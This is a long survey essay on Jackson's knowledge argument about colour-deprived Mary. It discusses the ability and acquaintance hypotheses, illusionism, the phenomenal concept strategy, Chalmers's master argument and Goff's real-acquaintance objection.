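The taxi driver's case raises a more general doubt about whether knowing how differs from knowing that. Gilbert Ryle made this distinction famous in 1949, and Lewis relied on it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something *is* knowing a fact. On their view, Mary knows how to imagine red if she knows, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for her to imagine red, and knows this under a "practical mode of presentation" (roughly, she thinks of the way as someone who can use it does). If they are right, Lewis's contrast fails, and the ability hypothesis cannot block Jackson's argument merely by calling Mary's new knowledge know-how.

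The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a repair that Yuri Cath proposed in 2009. Perhaps Mary already knew in her room that a certain method was a way for people to imagine red, but thought of it only in theoretical terms. After her release she knows this in a practical way, which is a new state of knowledge about a proposition she already knew. Stoljar also thinks, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* (2015), that Lewis has the resources to answer this objection.

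Cath's repair keeps the claim that matters to the dilemma, that no fact is missing, but it loses Lewis's simple explanation of why lessons don't help Mary. Lewis could say that lessons impart information and that she lacks an ability. On the repaired view, she lacks a way of thinking about something she already knows. A physicalist then has to explain, without mentioning a property she has yet to encounter, why she can't think about it that way in the room.

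### Acquaintance

Some philosophers deny that knowing what an experience is like consists in having abilities. Earl Conee (1994) described a Mary who has no visual imagination and stares attentively at a ripe tomato. She can't imagine seeing red, but while she looks at the tomato she surely knows what seeing red is like. Conee also described Martha, who is very good at visualising a shade midway between two others. Someone tells her that cherry red, which she has never seen, lies midway between burgundy red and fire red. She is now able to imagine cherry red, but Conee thinks she doesn't know what it is like to see it until she actually imagines it.

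Nemirow replied that by removing Mary's imagination, Conee may have removed her knowledge too, since we normally assume that anyone staring at a tomato can imagine its colour. But Cath (2024) points out in *Knowing What It Is Like* that Conee agrees that the knowledge and the ability to imagine normally go together, and asks only whether they must. Cath mentions a possible compromise in which people know what an experience is like by noticing it while they have it, and through Lewis's abilities once it is over.

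Conee's own view is the acquaintance hypothesis, on which Mary comes to know an experience much as someone might come to know a city or a person. This requires neither information nor abilities. She becomes acquainted with the experience by having it and noticing it. Conee can then say that the redness of seeing red is a physical property of certain brain processes. Mary already knew everything about that property, including who had experiences with it and when, but she had never been acquainted with it, just as a biographer may know all about a poet she has never met.

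Crane's answer to Lewis applies here too. The biographer who meets the poet usually learns some truths about him, such as how he laughs, and Mary may learn that red looks like this. A defender of Conee has to show that Mary becomes acquainted with the experience without also learning a truth.

One could defend Conee by saying that "knows what it is like" is ambiguous, a suggestion Cath takes from Stoljar. Someone who hates what it is like to have a toothache hates a feeling, while someone who wonders what it is like is asking a question that only a truth could answer. Perhaps Mary comes to know the feeling and already knew the answer to the question. Cath doubts this, because Mary could say on her release that she had always wondered what seeing red was like and that now she knows. If she is telling the truth, she has found the answer to her question.

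Conee anticipated something like this. He thought that Mary, before her release, could have pointed to somebody else who was attentively looking at something red and thought that red things look *that* way. Tye thinks this knowledge is intuitively different from what she has when "that" picks out her own experience. Cath agrees, and it does seem different. Suppose a child points at a wrapped present and says truly, "That is what I'm getting". When she unwraps it, she can say the same words about the same object, but she has obviously learned something. Conee could reply that the child learns further facts about the present, such as its shape, whereas Mary already knew every fact about the experience. But his opponents dispute that Mary knew every fact, so he cannot use it as a premise against them.

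Brie Gertler raised another difficulty in 1999, arguing that dualists can explain why having an experience is the most direct way to get to know its quality, and that physicalists can't. Physicalists can offer a partial explanation. People can introspect some of their own brain states but not anyone else's, so Mary has to have the experience herself to introspect it. This doesn't explain why she should learn anything from introspecting it that she couldn't learn from a complete description of the same brain state, which was the original question about Mary.

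### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson now agrees with Nemirow and Lewis that Mary gains only abilities. But he thinks nobody could know this without a theory of experience, and he offers one in *Mind and Illusion*.

Jackson first defends D2, understood as a claim about deduction, against physicalists who think that the physical necessitates experience in a way that no reasoning could reveal. He compares the case with the temperature of a gas. Suppose scientists know how a gas's molecules move and can explain everything the gas does. They could conclude that its temperature *is* the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, or that gases have no temperature, only molecular energy that explains whatever they had invoked temperature to explain. According to Jackson, the only reason to prefer the first conclusion is that temperature is whatever plays a certain role, which people can know from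 the concept of temperature alone. With that premise, the scientists can deduce the temperature from the facts about molecules.

Jackson then considers "bare physicalism", the hypothesis that the physical account is true and that nothing else is true except what follows from it by reasoning alone. This hypothesis is simple and explains as much as anyone can reasonably ask. If facts about experience did not follow from the physical account, he argues, physicalists would have no reason to believe in them. A fact is "deducible" in this sense if the physical account entails it, even if nobody ever carries out the deduction. For example, the universe's centre of gravity follows from the positions and masses of all its parts, though nobody will ever calculate it.

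This gives D2 the support that the story of Mary could not provide, although a physicalist can resist it. Scientists infer the temperature of a gas from what the gas does, but few people think they infer their own toothaches from anything. If we know about experience simply by having it, physicalists may have a reason to believe in it that they lack for temperature. Jackson would reply that physicalists must take all their evidence to be fixed by the physical nature of the world. Physicalists can agree and still say that some of this evidence is experience itself.

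Jackson's case against D4 begins with G. E. Moore's observation that when people try to attend to their experience of a tomato, they find only the tomato's apparent redness and roundness. Jackson concludes that the felt character of an experience is a matter of how it represents things as being. Redness is then like the magic in a belief about fairies. The belief represents that there are magical beings, but nothing magical exists, in the believer's head or anywhere else. Similarly, a person who sees red is in a state that represents something as red, and no part of the experience has to have a special quality of redness. Jackson thinks the mistake is to treat a property that an experience *represents* as a property that something actually *has*. On his view, Mary's lessons can't have left out the special quality of redness, because there is no such quality.

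A belief can represent a tomato as red without there being anything it is like to have the belief. So Jackson needs to say what makes the difference. He lists five features of sensory experience:

- it is rich, representing colour, shape, position and much else together;
- its parts are inseparable, so that nobody can see a thing's shape without seeing it as having some colour, counting black, white and grey;
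- it is immediate, unlike a belief that someone gets by reading a note;
- it represents things as affecting the perceiver, as when a sound seems to come from behind;
- it has a distinctive role in changing what the perceiver believes.

If a state has all of these features, "we get the phenomenology for free". In her room, Mary had beliefs about red things, but no state with these features that represented anything as red. When she is released, she enters such a state for the first time and becomes able to recognise, remember and imagine it. She lacked nothing else, so if she thinks she has also learned how things are, she is wrong.

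Jackson admits to a "residual feeling" that nobody could get redness out of the physical picture. He explains this feeling by the function of colour vision, which may have evolved to help animals find food against a forest background. The optical features that edible things share are complicated and hard to spot, but colour vision picks them out as quickly as it picks out roundness. Red therefore looks like a simple and obvious feature of tomatoes. Since no physical feature of tomatoes is like that, people take red for a non-physical one. This is a plausible account of why Jackson's conclusion would feel unsatisfying even if it were true, but the feeling would also be there if the conclusion were false.

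Jackson also has an answer to Crane. He thinks that when Mary says seeing red is like this, there is nothing suitable for "this" to refer to. Yet it could refer to the way her experience represents the tomato as being. Then her sentence may be true, and we can ask again whether she could have worked out in her room that experiences of red represent things as being *this* way. Jackson says there is no reason to doubt that she could, but concedes that an account of what such experiences represent will not be easy to find. Crane had noted that people who explain consciousness by representation do not usually think their theory answers the knowledge argument by itself, and they seem right to be cautious. If red experiences represent tomatoes as having a simple property that nothing has, Mary still needs to know *which* property, and that looks about as hard as knowing what red is like.

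### Illusionism

Jackson's view is close to illusionism, which is more radical. Illusionists hold that experiences seem to have phenomenal properties, the qualities that supposedly make up what it is like to have them, but that no experience has any. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, thinks that physicalist theories like Jackson's tend to explain why people would *judge* that their experiences have a felt quality, and then claim to have explained the quality itself. He proposes to drop that claim.

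Frankish compares the options with three responses to someone who apparently moves objects by thought alone. Scientists might revise physics to make room for psychic forces, as dualists do for consciousness. They might look for a known force, such as electromagnetism, that the person is really using. Or they might conclude that it is a trick and try to find out how it works, which is how illusionists treat consciousness.

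Illusionists do not deny that people see tomatoes or have toothaches, or that people can introspect these states. They hold that when someone sees red, the brain has a complicated physical property that introspection misrepresents as a simple quality. Frankish calls this a quasi-phenomenal property. Nicholas Humphrey compares the illusion to the Penrose triangle, a solid figure that people can draw but nobody could build. Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that looks exactly like one from a single angle. Anyone who walks round the object can see its real shape, but on Humphrey's view introspection gives us only the one angle.

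Physicalists who find this extravagant often prefer a milder position, on which phenomenal properties are real and physical, and introspection is wrong only in presenting them as, for example, private or indescribable. Frankish doubts that this position is stable. If a felt quality is more than whatever causes us to believe in felt qualities, physicalists must say what more it is and why it is any easier to explain than before. If it is nothing more, the milder position is just illusionism. A physicalist can decline to answer and accept that an identity between a feeling and a brain process may never be explained, but Frankish thinks many will not want to do so.

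Frankish has two main arguments for illusionism. First, even many dualists accept that phenomenal properties, if non-physical, play no part in causing what people say and believe about them. We have a reason to discount a belief when its causes have nothing to do with its subject matter, as may be true of many beliefs about UFOs. The second argument applies whether or not phenomenal properties are physical. They could affect a person's thoughts only if the person's mind represented them, but representations can be wrong, and nobody can check these by introspecting harder. Since the properties resist explanation and show up from only one point of view, Frankish thinks the best explanation is that they don't exist.

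Illusionists have to explain why people believe so firmly in phenomenal properties that nothing has, rather than how a brain could produce such properties. Frankish calls this the illusion problem. Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to the icons on a computer screen, which let people control the machine without understanding it. Michael Graziano proposes, more specifically, that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention that represents this complicated process as a simple relation of awareness between a subject and a piece of information. Because the model is always there and leaves out the mechanism, people conclude that they have a mysterious inner awareness.

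In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer argues that such theories miss part of what needs explaining. Most people who learn that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal readily accept it, even though one line still looks longer. But when people hear that consciousness is an illusion, many find the idea close to absurd. Kammerer calls the problem of explaining this reaction the illusion meta-problem. He thinks that Graziano's theory does not solve it, and neither does Derk Pereboom's similar hypothesis that introspection represents experiences as having qualitative natures they lack. The fact that introspection keeps misrepresenting our experiences can't explain the reaction by itself, because vision keeps misrepresenting the lines too.

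Kammerer is sympathetic to illusionism and thinks someone could solve the problem. A solution would also help illusionists answer the objection that their theory is implausible, because if a theory predicts its own implausibility, that implausibility can't fairly be held against it. They would still need independent reasons to believe the theory.

### Is seeming already experience?

The most common objection to illusionism is that an illusion of experience would itself be an experience. Something can look like a Penrose triangle without being one, but it is hard to see how something could feel like pain without being pain. Galen Strawson says that "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain" (quoted in Shabasson 2024, *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*). Karak (2024), in *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?*, likewise objects that phenomenal illusions themselves involve seeming. *From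 cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI systems, restates the objection as a "bootstrapping problem" for illusionists.

Frankish replies that "seeming" has two meanings. In one sense, seeming to have a felt quality means having an inner experience with that quality, so nobody could seem to have it without having it. Illusionists instead mean that a person's introspection *represents* an experience as having the quality. A representation need not have the quality it represents, just as the word "green" need not be green. A critic may insist that an introspective representation of a greenish feel must itself have that feel, but illusionists deny this, and the critic needs an argument for it.

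The reply succeeds against the charge of self-contradiction, but a critic can still claim that phenomenal properties are data, and that a theory that denies them fails to fit the evidence. Frankish thinks this claim requires infallible contact with our own experiences, which no causal process could provide. David Chalmers accepts that we have such direct contact, and calls it acquaintance. Frankish objects that it would be useless, because a person has to represent an experience to think about it, remember it or tell anyone about it, and the representation can be wrong.

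Shabasson tries to use the apparent infallibility of introspection to argue against belief in phenomenal properties. Suppose introspection can be wrong, and someone builds a chamber that makes it as wrong as possible for ten minutes. On one setting, you are in terrible pain, but it seems to you to be intense pleasure, and you remember it that way afterwards. On the other, you are in a state of intense pleasure that seems to you to be agony. Shabasson expects that you would choose the first setting. If so, you care only about how the state seems to you, and the supposed pain behind the seeming plays no role in your choice.

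Most people would probably choose as Shabasson predicts. But a believer in phenomenal properties can say that they do so because seeming to be in intense pleasure *feels good*. The chamber would then show that the feeling belongs to the awareness and not to some further state behind it, which is roughly Strawson's view. Since the chamber alone doesn't rule that view out, Shabasson needs to show that awareness can't have a feeling of its own to get to illusionism. He argues separately against views that locate consciousness in awareness alone.

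Illusionism is therefore coherent, as far as these arguments show, but far from established. Frankish presents it as a research programme. How much confidence it deserves depends on whether a future account of introspection can explain our belief in phenomenal properties so well that we no longer feel justified in holding it.

### Which half of the dilemma do they accept?

Lewis, Conee, Jackson and Frankish all say, or can say, that every fact is physical and that a third-person description could include every fact about experience. This is the dilemma's first option, which they try to make believable, so their views don't add a third.

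If D2 and D4 are about understanding, Lewis and Conee accept D4 but reject D2, because they think lessons could not give Mary this understanding even if the world is entirely physical. So the ability and acquaintance hypotheses fall under the first option if the dilemma is about facts, but avoid the dilemma if it is about understanding.

Howell thinks that they concede too much by doing this. He argues that the main physicalist replies to the knowledge argument, including the ability hypothesis, turn into versions of the acquaintance reply. That reply grants that someone could have all the objective information about the world without fully understanding it, which is the main premise of his argument against objectivism. A follower of Lewis can answer that objectivism is a claim about facts, so incomplete understanding counts against it only if the person is missing a fact. Deciding whether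 a fact is missing means returning to the question of what Mary learns when she says that red looks like this.

Illusionists have less to concede, since on their view there are no phenomenal properties for Mary to have failed to understand. But an illusionist need not be a physicalist. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion if physicalism is true, and that no intermediate position is tenable. He accepts illusionism but rejects physicalism, partly because he argues that a purely physicalist illusionism would leave our judgements about consciousness with no rational basis and undermine the evidence from which we formed our physical conception of the world.

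## One fact known through two concepts

Many physicalists agree with Crane that Mary learns a truth when she first sees red, but deny that the truth is about anything new. They say she already knew about the experience of seeing red, because it is a brain process she had studied. After her release, she can think about that process in a second way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "New Knowledge/Old Fact View" and lists more than a dozen philosophers who have defended versions of it. Whether they are right depends partly on when two pieces of knowledge count as knowledge of one fact.

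### Fine facts and coarse facts

People once called a bright object in the evening sky "Hesperus" and a bright object in the morning sky "Phosphorus". Both objects are the planet Venus. Crane imagines Vladimir, who knows that Hesperus shines in the evening but does not know that Phosphorus does.

If facts are arrangements of objects and properties in the world (coarse facts), Vladimir is missing none, since there is one planet and it shines in the evening. If we count facts by what people learn (fine facts), as Crane does, Vladimir is missing one, because he would learn something if a friend told him that Phosphorus shines in the evening.

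Suppose that seeing red is brain state B, and that Mary read this in her room. When she sees a tomato, she thinks, "Seeing red is like this", and she can infer that being in brain state B is like this. If "like this" refers to a physical property of state B, she already knew about both the state and the property, so she has learned no new coarse fact. But she could not have had this thought in her room, so she has learned a new fine fact.

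Some physicalists say that Mary learns nothing and merely gains a new "mode of access" to what she already knew. Crane thinks their own comparison with Hesperus and Phosphorus refutes them. Astronomers discovered that Hesperus is Phosphorus, and if coming to know a thing in a new way were never new knowledge, they would have learned nothing, which is absurd. Crane is surely right. Physicalists who compare Mary to Vladimir should admit that she learns a new fine fact, and argue that this is compatible with physicalism.

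D. H. Mellor provides terms for saying so. According to Crane, in *The Facts of Causation* (1995) Mellor treats facts as the "shadows" of truths, so that if it is true that Phosphorus shines in the evening, it is a fact that it does. He calls the things in the world that make truths true "facta". One factum can make several truths true, so the existence of two facts doesn't imply the existence of two facta. Which facta exist is an empirical question, as is which properties exist. Mellor could therefore have said that Mary learns a new fact, and that a factum she already knew about makes it true. Instead he adopted the ability hypothesis and denied that she learns any fact.

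Crane doubts that this distinction helps people who accept subjective truths but want to deny that anything subjective makes them true. Mary's experience of the tomato is part of what makes it true that red looks like this. The experience is subjective in that it could not exist without a subject, and nobody in the debate denies that it exists. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep subjectivity out of the world altogether, but most physicalists don't need to do that. They can say that an experience makes Mary's thought true, provided the experience is physical.

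### Two kinds of physical information

Horgan found an ambiguity in Jackson's use of "physical" that parallels Mellor's distinction between facts and facta. In Horgan's terms, a sentence gives *explicitly* physical information if it belongs to an adequate physical theory or follows from one. It gives *ontologically* physical information if it concerns only physical things, properties and relations.

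If seeing red is brain state B, Mary's sentence "Seeing red is like this" is ontologically physical, because it is about a brain state and one of that state's physical properties. But it is not explicitly physical, because no physical theory contains or implies it.

An argument built from D2, D3 and D4 can equivocate between these senses. Mary's surprise supports D4 as a claim about fine facts. If "physical" means "explicitly physical", D2 is hard to deny, and together with D4 it implies that some fine fact is not explicitly physical. But physicalists have no reason to accept that such a fact would make physicalism false. D3 is much more plausible when it concerns coarse facts that are not ontologically physical, and Mary's story does not establish that any exist.

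Pointing out this slide does not show that physicalism is true. A dualist will say that "like this" expresses a non-physical property, so Mary's sentence is not ontologically physical either. The dualist needs a principle that leads from new fine facts to new coarse ones.

Howell, in *The Knowledge Argument and the Implications of Phenomenal Knowledge*, describes a principle called "Disguise Depends upon Ignorance". It says that anyone who learns an old fact in a new guise was previously ignorant of some other fact or had made a mistake in reasoning. For example, Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly and later learns that Clark Kent can fly. These are the same coarse fact, since Clark is Superman, but Lois had also been ignorant of other facts, such as that Clark carries spandex in his briefcase. Mary knows every physical fact and reasons perfectly, so if the principle has no exceptions,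 she must have been ignorant of a non-physical fact. A related argument holds that one thing can appear in two ways only if it has two properties. Physicalists have to reply that experience is an exception to such principles and explain why.

### Phenomenal concepts

The usual explanation is that we think about our experiences with phenomenal concepts, which work unlike any others. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, follows Stoljar in calling this the phenomenal concept strategy. Its supporters agree that nobody can deduce what an experience is like from facts about the brain, but they attribute this to our concepts and hold that the experience is still a brain process. If they can also explain in physical terms how people come to have such concepts, they will have a physical explanation of why we find an explanatory gap. Chalmers describes this as the next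 best thing to a physical explanation of consciousness.

For the strategy to work, phenomenal concepts must be isolated from physical concepts, meaning that no amount of reasoning leads from one to the other. It is not enough that people have to see red before they can have the phenomenal concept of seeing red. Howell points out that someone who had the concept, as Marianna did when she looked at the slides, still could not deduce truths that use it from scientific knowledge.

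Papineau explains this isolation by a contrast with water. Our everyday concept of water invokes a causal role, roughly being the stuff that falls as rain and quenches thirst. A complete list of physical truths would include the fact that H2O plays this role, so we could arguably deduce all the truths about water from the list. If the concept of seeing red invokes no causal role, we could not match anything on the list with it.

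Supporters disagree about how a concept could refer to a brain state without describing it. Brian Loar's influential answer is that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. A hiker might recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing its name or biology. The hiker's concept still picks out the cactus through some further property, such as the kind of experience these cacti cause. Loar thinks a phenomenal concept needs no further property, because the brain property that triggers the concept is also the property it refers to. On this account, Mary cannot recognise the experience of red from a textbook description because only the experience triggers the concept, and reading does not give her the experience.

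Critics object that triggering is too thin a relation. Smoke triggers a smoke alarm, but the alarm does not know what smoke is like. When people attend to an experience, its quality seems present to them, and Loar's account appears to leave this out.

Papineau, in his earlier work, and Balog, in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012), answer that the concept of an experience contains the experience itself. In the sentence "'Rome' has four letters", the quotation marks let us refer to a word by displaying it. Similarly, when someone attends to a pain and thinks about it, the pain is literally part of the thought, and the thought is about pain because it contains pain. A thought about water, by contrast, doesn't need to contain water.

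This view would explain why Mary can't form the concept in her room, where she hasn't had the experience it must contain. It would also explain why she can't deduce that the concept applies to brain state B. The concept picks out its object by containing an example of it, so no description in her books will match the concept. And since the thought contains an experience, there is something it is like to have the thought, which is why people seem to grasp the experience so vividly.

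One objection is that people can think about pain without being in pain. Balog replies that only thoughts about one's own current experience have to contain that experience. Thoughts about last year's toothache, or somebody else's, do not contain pain, but they depend on thoughts that do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau had abandoned the quotational theory by 2007 and come to treat phenomenal concepts as a special case of perceptual concepts.

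Carruthers and Veillet (2007) write in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* that however much physical information people have, they can always intelligibly think that it might all be true while *this* feeling was absent. They argue that if phenomenal concepts would make that thought available even in a purely physical world, then our ability to think it is no evidence against physicalism.

The strategy may explain less about dualism's appeal than its supporters sometimes hope. Papineau, himself a physicalist, thinks it was always highly implausible that the gap between the two kinds of concept explains why people have dualist intuitions, and he seems right. Nobody can deduce from the names alone that Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, but people who are told this don't keep feeling that there must be two men. Many people who are told that pain is a brain process still feel that there must be two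 things, so something other than the gap must cause that feeling.

Derek Ball and Michael Tye argued in 2009 that there are no phenomenal concepts, in the sense of concepts that people can have only if they have had the relevant experience. A patient who knows very little about arthritis can still wonder whether he has it, because he belongs to a community whose doctors understand the word. In the same way, Mary can think in her room that seeing red is probably nothing like feeling hungry. When she gets out, she can say "I was right!", which suggests that she is using the same concept as before.

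Torin Alter replies that Mary has the concept beforehand only by deferring to other people, and masters it when she sees red. The physicalist can then revise the original theory to refer to mastering the concept instead of possessing it. Howell thinks this change would not affect the outcome of the debate, because borrowing a concept from other people would not help Mary deduce what she is missing.

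### Chalmers's master argument

Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can do everything the strategy requires. Let P be the complete physical truth about the world, and let C be the claim that people have whatever special concepts a particular physicalist proposes. P has to explain C, and C has to explain our "epistemic situation", which covers which of our beliefs are true and how well justified they are. Chalmers's "master argument" is that C can't satisfy both requirements:

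1. If we can conceive of P without C, then C is not physically explained.
2. If we cannot conceive of P without C, then C does not explain our epistemic situation.
3. Therefore, either C is not physically explained or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

In this argument, we can conceive of something only if we cannot rule it out by reasoning alone. Chalmers asks us to conceive of zombies, creatures physically identical to us that have no experiences, without assuming that they are possible. His opponents accept that zombies are conceivable but say that they are impossible, just as water without H2O is impossible. The issue is whether a zombie would have the concepts that C describes.

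If we can conceive of zombies without these concepts, then P does not make clear why we have the concepts, just as it does not make clear why we have experiences. The physicalist has then only replaced one explanatory gap with another. This half of the argument would be too easy if C said only that we have concepts of our experiences, since zombies have no experiences. Chalmers therefore lets physicalists describe the concepts in neutral terms, for example as concepts that people use in introspection and that contain the states they refer to. Such a description leaves open whether zombies have the concepts.

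Now suppose that any zombie we can conceive of has the concepts. Chalmers imagines Zombie Mary leaving her black-and-white room and looking at a tomato. She learns to classify red things together, and perhaps she can think, "I am in this state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to be in that state, so she does not find out what it is like to see red. Since Mary and Zombie Mary both have the concepts, but only Mary gains this knowledge, the concepts cannot explain how Mary gains it.

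Chalmers also imagines two zombies arguing. The first says that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond how they function, and the second denies it. Chalmers and the physicalists he is criticising would side with the first if the argument took place in our world, but in the zombie world the second seems to be right. If so, some of our true beliefs about consciousness correspond to false beliefs in zombies, and zombies do not share our epistemic situation.

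The quotational view illustrates the argument. Suppose an engineer builds a system that thinks about its own neural state N through a representation that contains N, as this view describes. We would expect the system to register that it is in "this state", but not to know anything about what N is like in itself. If the engineer replaced N with a different state, M, that had the same causes and effects, the system would not notice. Chalmers calls such an account "thin", because it is easy to explain physically but does not explain what Mary learns. If we assume from the start that N is a felt experience, the account becomes "thick". It may then explain what Mary learns, but it assumes the experience that physicalists were trying to explain.

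### Papineau's and Balog's replies

Howell restates the master argument without zombies. If C follows from P, Mary can learn all about C in her room, so it's unclear how C could explain why she learns something new when she leaves. According to Howell, Papineau replies that while Mary is in her room, she can study the state that C describes but can't *be* in it. The contents of Papineau's paper *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* list this reply as "The Dilemma Embraced".

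This is a good answer to Howell's version. A doctor can know everything about fever without having a temperature, and nobody thinks this casts doubt on medicine. But it doesn't deal with Zombie Mary, who also leaves her room and enters the relevant physical state. The physicalist could say that she learns something just as substantial as Mary does. Chalmers thinks Papineau is inclined to say this about a zombie made of silicon. Chalmers objects that we are then thinking about creatures that have something else in place of consciousness, which he calls "schmonsciousness", and know it as well as we know our experiences. These creatures aren't zombies, because a zombie was supposed to have a much poorer inner life than ours, with nothing of the kind to know about.

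Murillo-Lara objects to the use of zombies in the second half of the argument. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have. If a creature needs all our psychological attributes to share our epistemic situation, then zombies fail to share it for that reason, and they are no use for testing whether C explains it. This objection has some force. When a struck match fails to light in a vacuum, striking may still be part of the explanation of why matches light, but it can't be the whole explanation. Physicalists who want C to be the whole explanation still have a problem.

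Balog accepts both halves of the dilemma but denies that they threaten physicalism. She points out that C can be stated in two vocabularies. In phenomenal terms, C is the claim that our concepts contain felt experiences. This claim explains what Mary learns, but no physical description makes clear why it is true. In physical terms, C is the claim that certain neural representations contain certain neural states. Physics can explain why this is true, but the claim does not explain what Mary learns. According to Balog, the two statements express the same fact. Whether one fact makes another intelligible can depend on how we describe them, so a fact that is intelligible under one description can be baffling under another.

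Chalmers anticipated a reply like this and thinks it makes the strategy redundant. Physicalists originally appealed to phenomenal concepts to show that a gap in our understanding need not be a gap in the world. If C leaves a second gap, they need some other reason to think that this gap is harmless, and that reason would presumably have dealt with the first gap as well. Balog answers that phenomenal concepts explain both gaps. She agrees that this assumes that gaps in understanding do not always indicate gaps in the world, but says Chalmers has to assume that they do. She concludes that the result is a stalemate, in which each side can defeat the other if allowed its own starting point.

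Chalmers seems right that the strategy gives nobody a new reason to become a physicalist, but Balog doesn't need to provide one to resist the dilemma. D2 is supposed to bind all physicalists. If she has a consistent account of a physical world in which some truths about experience can't be deduced from any third-person description, then physicalists don't have to accept D2 as a claim about deduction. Her opponents could show that the account is inconsistent only by using the disputed principle. In *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, Balog goes further and suggests that physicalism and dualism may both be true, as descriptions of one reality in different conceptual schemes.

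Both replies rely on phenomenal concepts being isolated from physical ones, which may be an accident of how human brains work. If so, Howell notes, the strategy explains only why humans cannot deduce what experiences are like. In *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, Yetter-Chappell describes an agent with full general physical knowledge and phenomenal concepts, whose wiring lets her immediately work out which experiences go with which physical states. Yetter-Chappell argues that this agent's knowledge would be a priori, and that an ideal reasoner would therefore face no gap. A defender of the strategy could reply that the wiring merely causes the agent to move reliably from one belief to another, without deducing the second from the first. If Yetter-Chappell is right, physicalists like Balog are wrong about the gap, and D2 may be true after all when read as a claim about deduction.

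### Should acquaintance reveal what an experience is?

The master argument concerns what phenomenal concepts can explain. Goff's objection to the strategy, in *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, concerns what we learn through them. He would have no objection to combining phenomenal concepts with physicalism if they picked out brain states without giving us any knowledge of them, but he thinks we know our experiences far better than that.

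Goff illustrates this with a game in which he has to guess his friend David's favourite property. Before David gives the answer, Goff can refer to it as "David's favourite property", but in an obvious sense he does not know what it is. Then David says that it is being spherical. Goff knows that for a thing to be spherical is for all the points on its surface to be the same distance from its centre, so he now knows the property's real nature. He thinks we know the real nature of pain in this sense when we attend to it. He calls the relation that makes this possible "real acquaintance", and argues as follows:

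1. We are really acquainted with the felt qualities of our experiences.
2. If we are, and those qualities have a physical or functional nature, then introspection can reveal that nature.
3. Introspection reveals no such nature.
4. Therefore, the qualities do not have a physical or functional nature, and physicalism is false.

Supporters of the phenomenal concept strategy have to accept the third premise. If attending to a pain revealed it to be a brain process, there would be no gap for the strategy to explain.

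Goff supports the first premise partly by saying that this is how things seem. He also thinks that real acquaintance best explains two kinds of knowledge. Someone in agony after losing a leg can be certain that she feels like *that*, with a certainty she can't have that the hospital isn't a dream. And people can know without investigation that the experience of seeing red is more like that of seeing orange than that of seeing green.

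According to Goff, physicalists who use the strategy can explain either our certainty about our experiences or our knowledge of how they resemble one another, but not both. If a thought about agony contains the agony, the thought can't be false, which may account for the certainty. But if the concept doesn't reveal the nature of what it contains, it's hard to see how we could know about resemblances just by thinking about them. Janet Levin and Robert Schroer build some information about resemblance or composition into phenomenal concepts. On their accounts, however, we presumably need a reliable brain mechanism to match concepts to our current experience, and we lose the certainty because that mechanism can go wrong.

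Physicalists can question how much certainty there is to explain. Goff means complete certainty. But a physicalist could say only that a person in agony has excellent reason to believe she is in agony and could hardly bring herself to doubt it, and this doesn't obviously leave anything out. The argument from resemblance seems harder to answer.

Balog answers the main argument by saying that acquaintance reveals the nature of an experience in one sense but not in another. When we attend to a pain, the property we are thinking about is itself present in the thought, and we know what it is like to have it. But the thought does not analyse the property, so we do not learn from it that the property is physical. Balog suggests that physicalists should describe acquaintance as the *presence* of the experience, not as a direct grasp of its essence. In Goff's terms, she rejects the first premise.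 However, most people who attend to a pain feel that they know what pain really is, and she has to say that they know this only in her limited sense.

A bolder physicalist could keep the first premise and reject the second. On this view, which Goff calls "dual revelation", introspection gives us complete knowledge of the nature of pain and a finished neuroscience would too, but no reasoning connects the two. Goff finds this hard to understand, because there do not seem to be two unconnected accounts of what it is to be spherical or to be a prime number. He adds that dual revelation would let people believe in almost anything without violating Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not believe in more things than we need to. Someone who wanted a guardian angel could avoid adding anything to the world by saying that the angel is identical with her bedspread, and that the angel's loving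 nature and the bedspread's woven one are a single nature known in two ways.

The bedspread is a weaker counterexample than it looks. We have overwhelming reason to believe in pain, and evidence that it comes and goes with certain brain events. We have no comparable reason to believe in the angel, whether or not it would be an addition to the world. So physicalists can accept dual revelation for pain and reject it for bedspreads without being arbitrary. Goff's more serious objection is that, on this view, a being who completely understood the nature of pain and of the brain process would still be surprised to find that she could not create one without the other. Physicalists who choose dual revelation have to accept that some necessary connections would remain unintelligible even to someone who completely understood the things they connect.

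## Whether physicalism needs every fact to be physical

Physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts deny that Mary learns a new coarse fact. A physicalist could instead accept that she learns one and that no physics book contains it, and remain a physicalist by rejecting D3, the premise that physicalism is false if some fact is not physical.

D3 looks doubtful even before we consider experience. It is a fact that 7 is prime, but this does not seem to be a fact about matter or energy. If there are no angels, that is also a fact, and a list of all the particles in the universe would not include it. Yet nobody has refuted physicalism by pointing to arithmetic, so either these facts are physical after all or physicalists never meant that every fact is physical.

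### Three versions of physicalism

We can call a fact *narrowly* physical if it is one of the basic facts of a completed physics. Physicalists might then mean any of the following.

| Version | Claim | Is D3 true if "physical" means narrowly physical? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every fact is a narrowly physical fact or a combination of such facts | Yes |
| Supervenience | The narrowly physical facts metaphysically necessitate all other facts | No |
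| Grounding | All other facts hold wholly in virtue of narrowly physical facts | No |

The identity version entails the other two, because if every fact is physical, there are no other facts to be necessitated or grounded. Neither of the others entails the identity version. For example, a scarlet shirt is red in virtue of being scarlet, and anything scarlet must be red, but being red is not the same as being scarlet, since a crimson shirt is also red.

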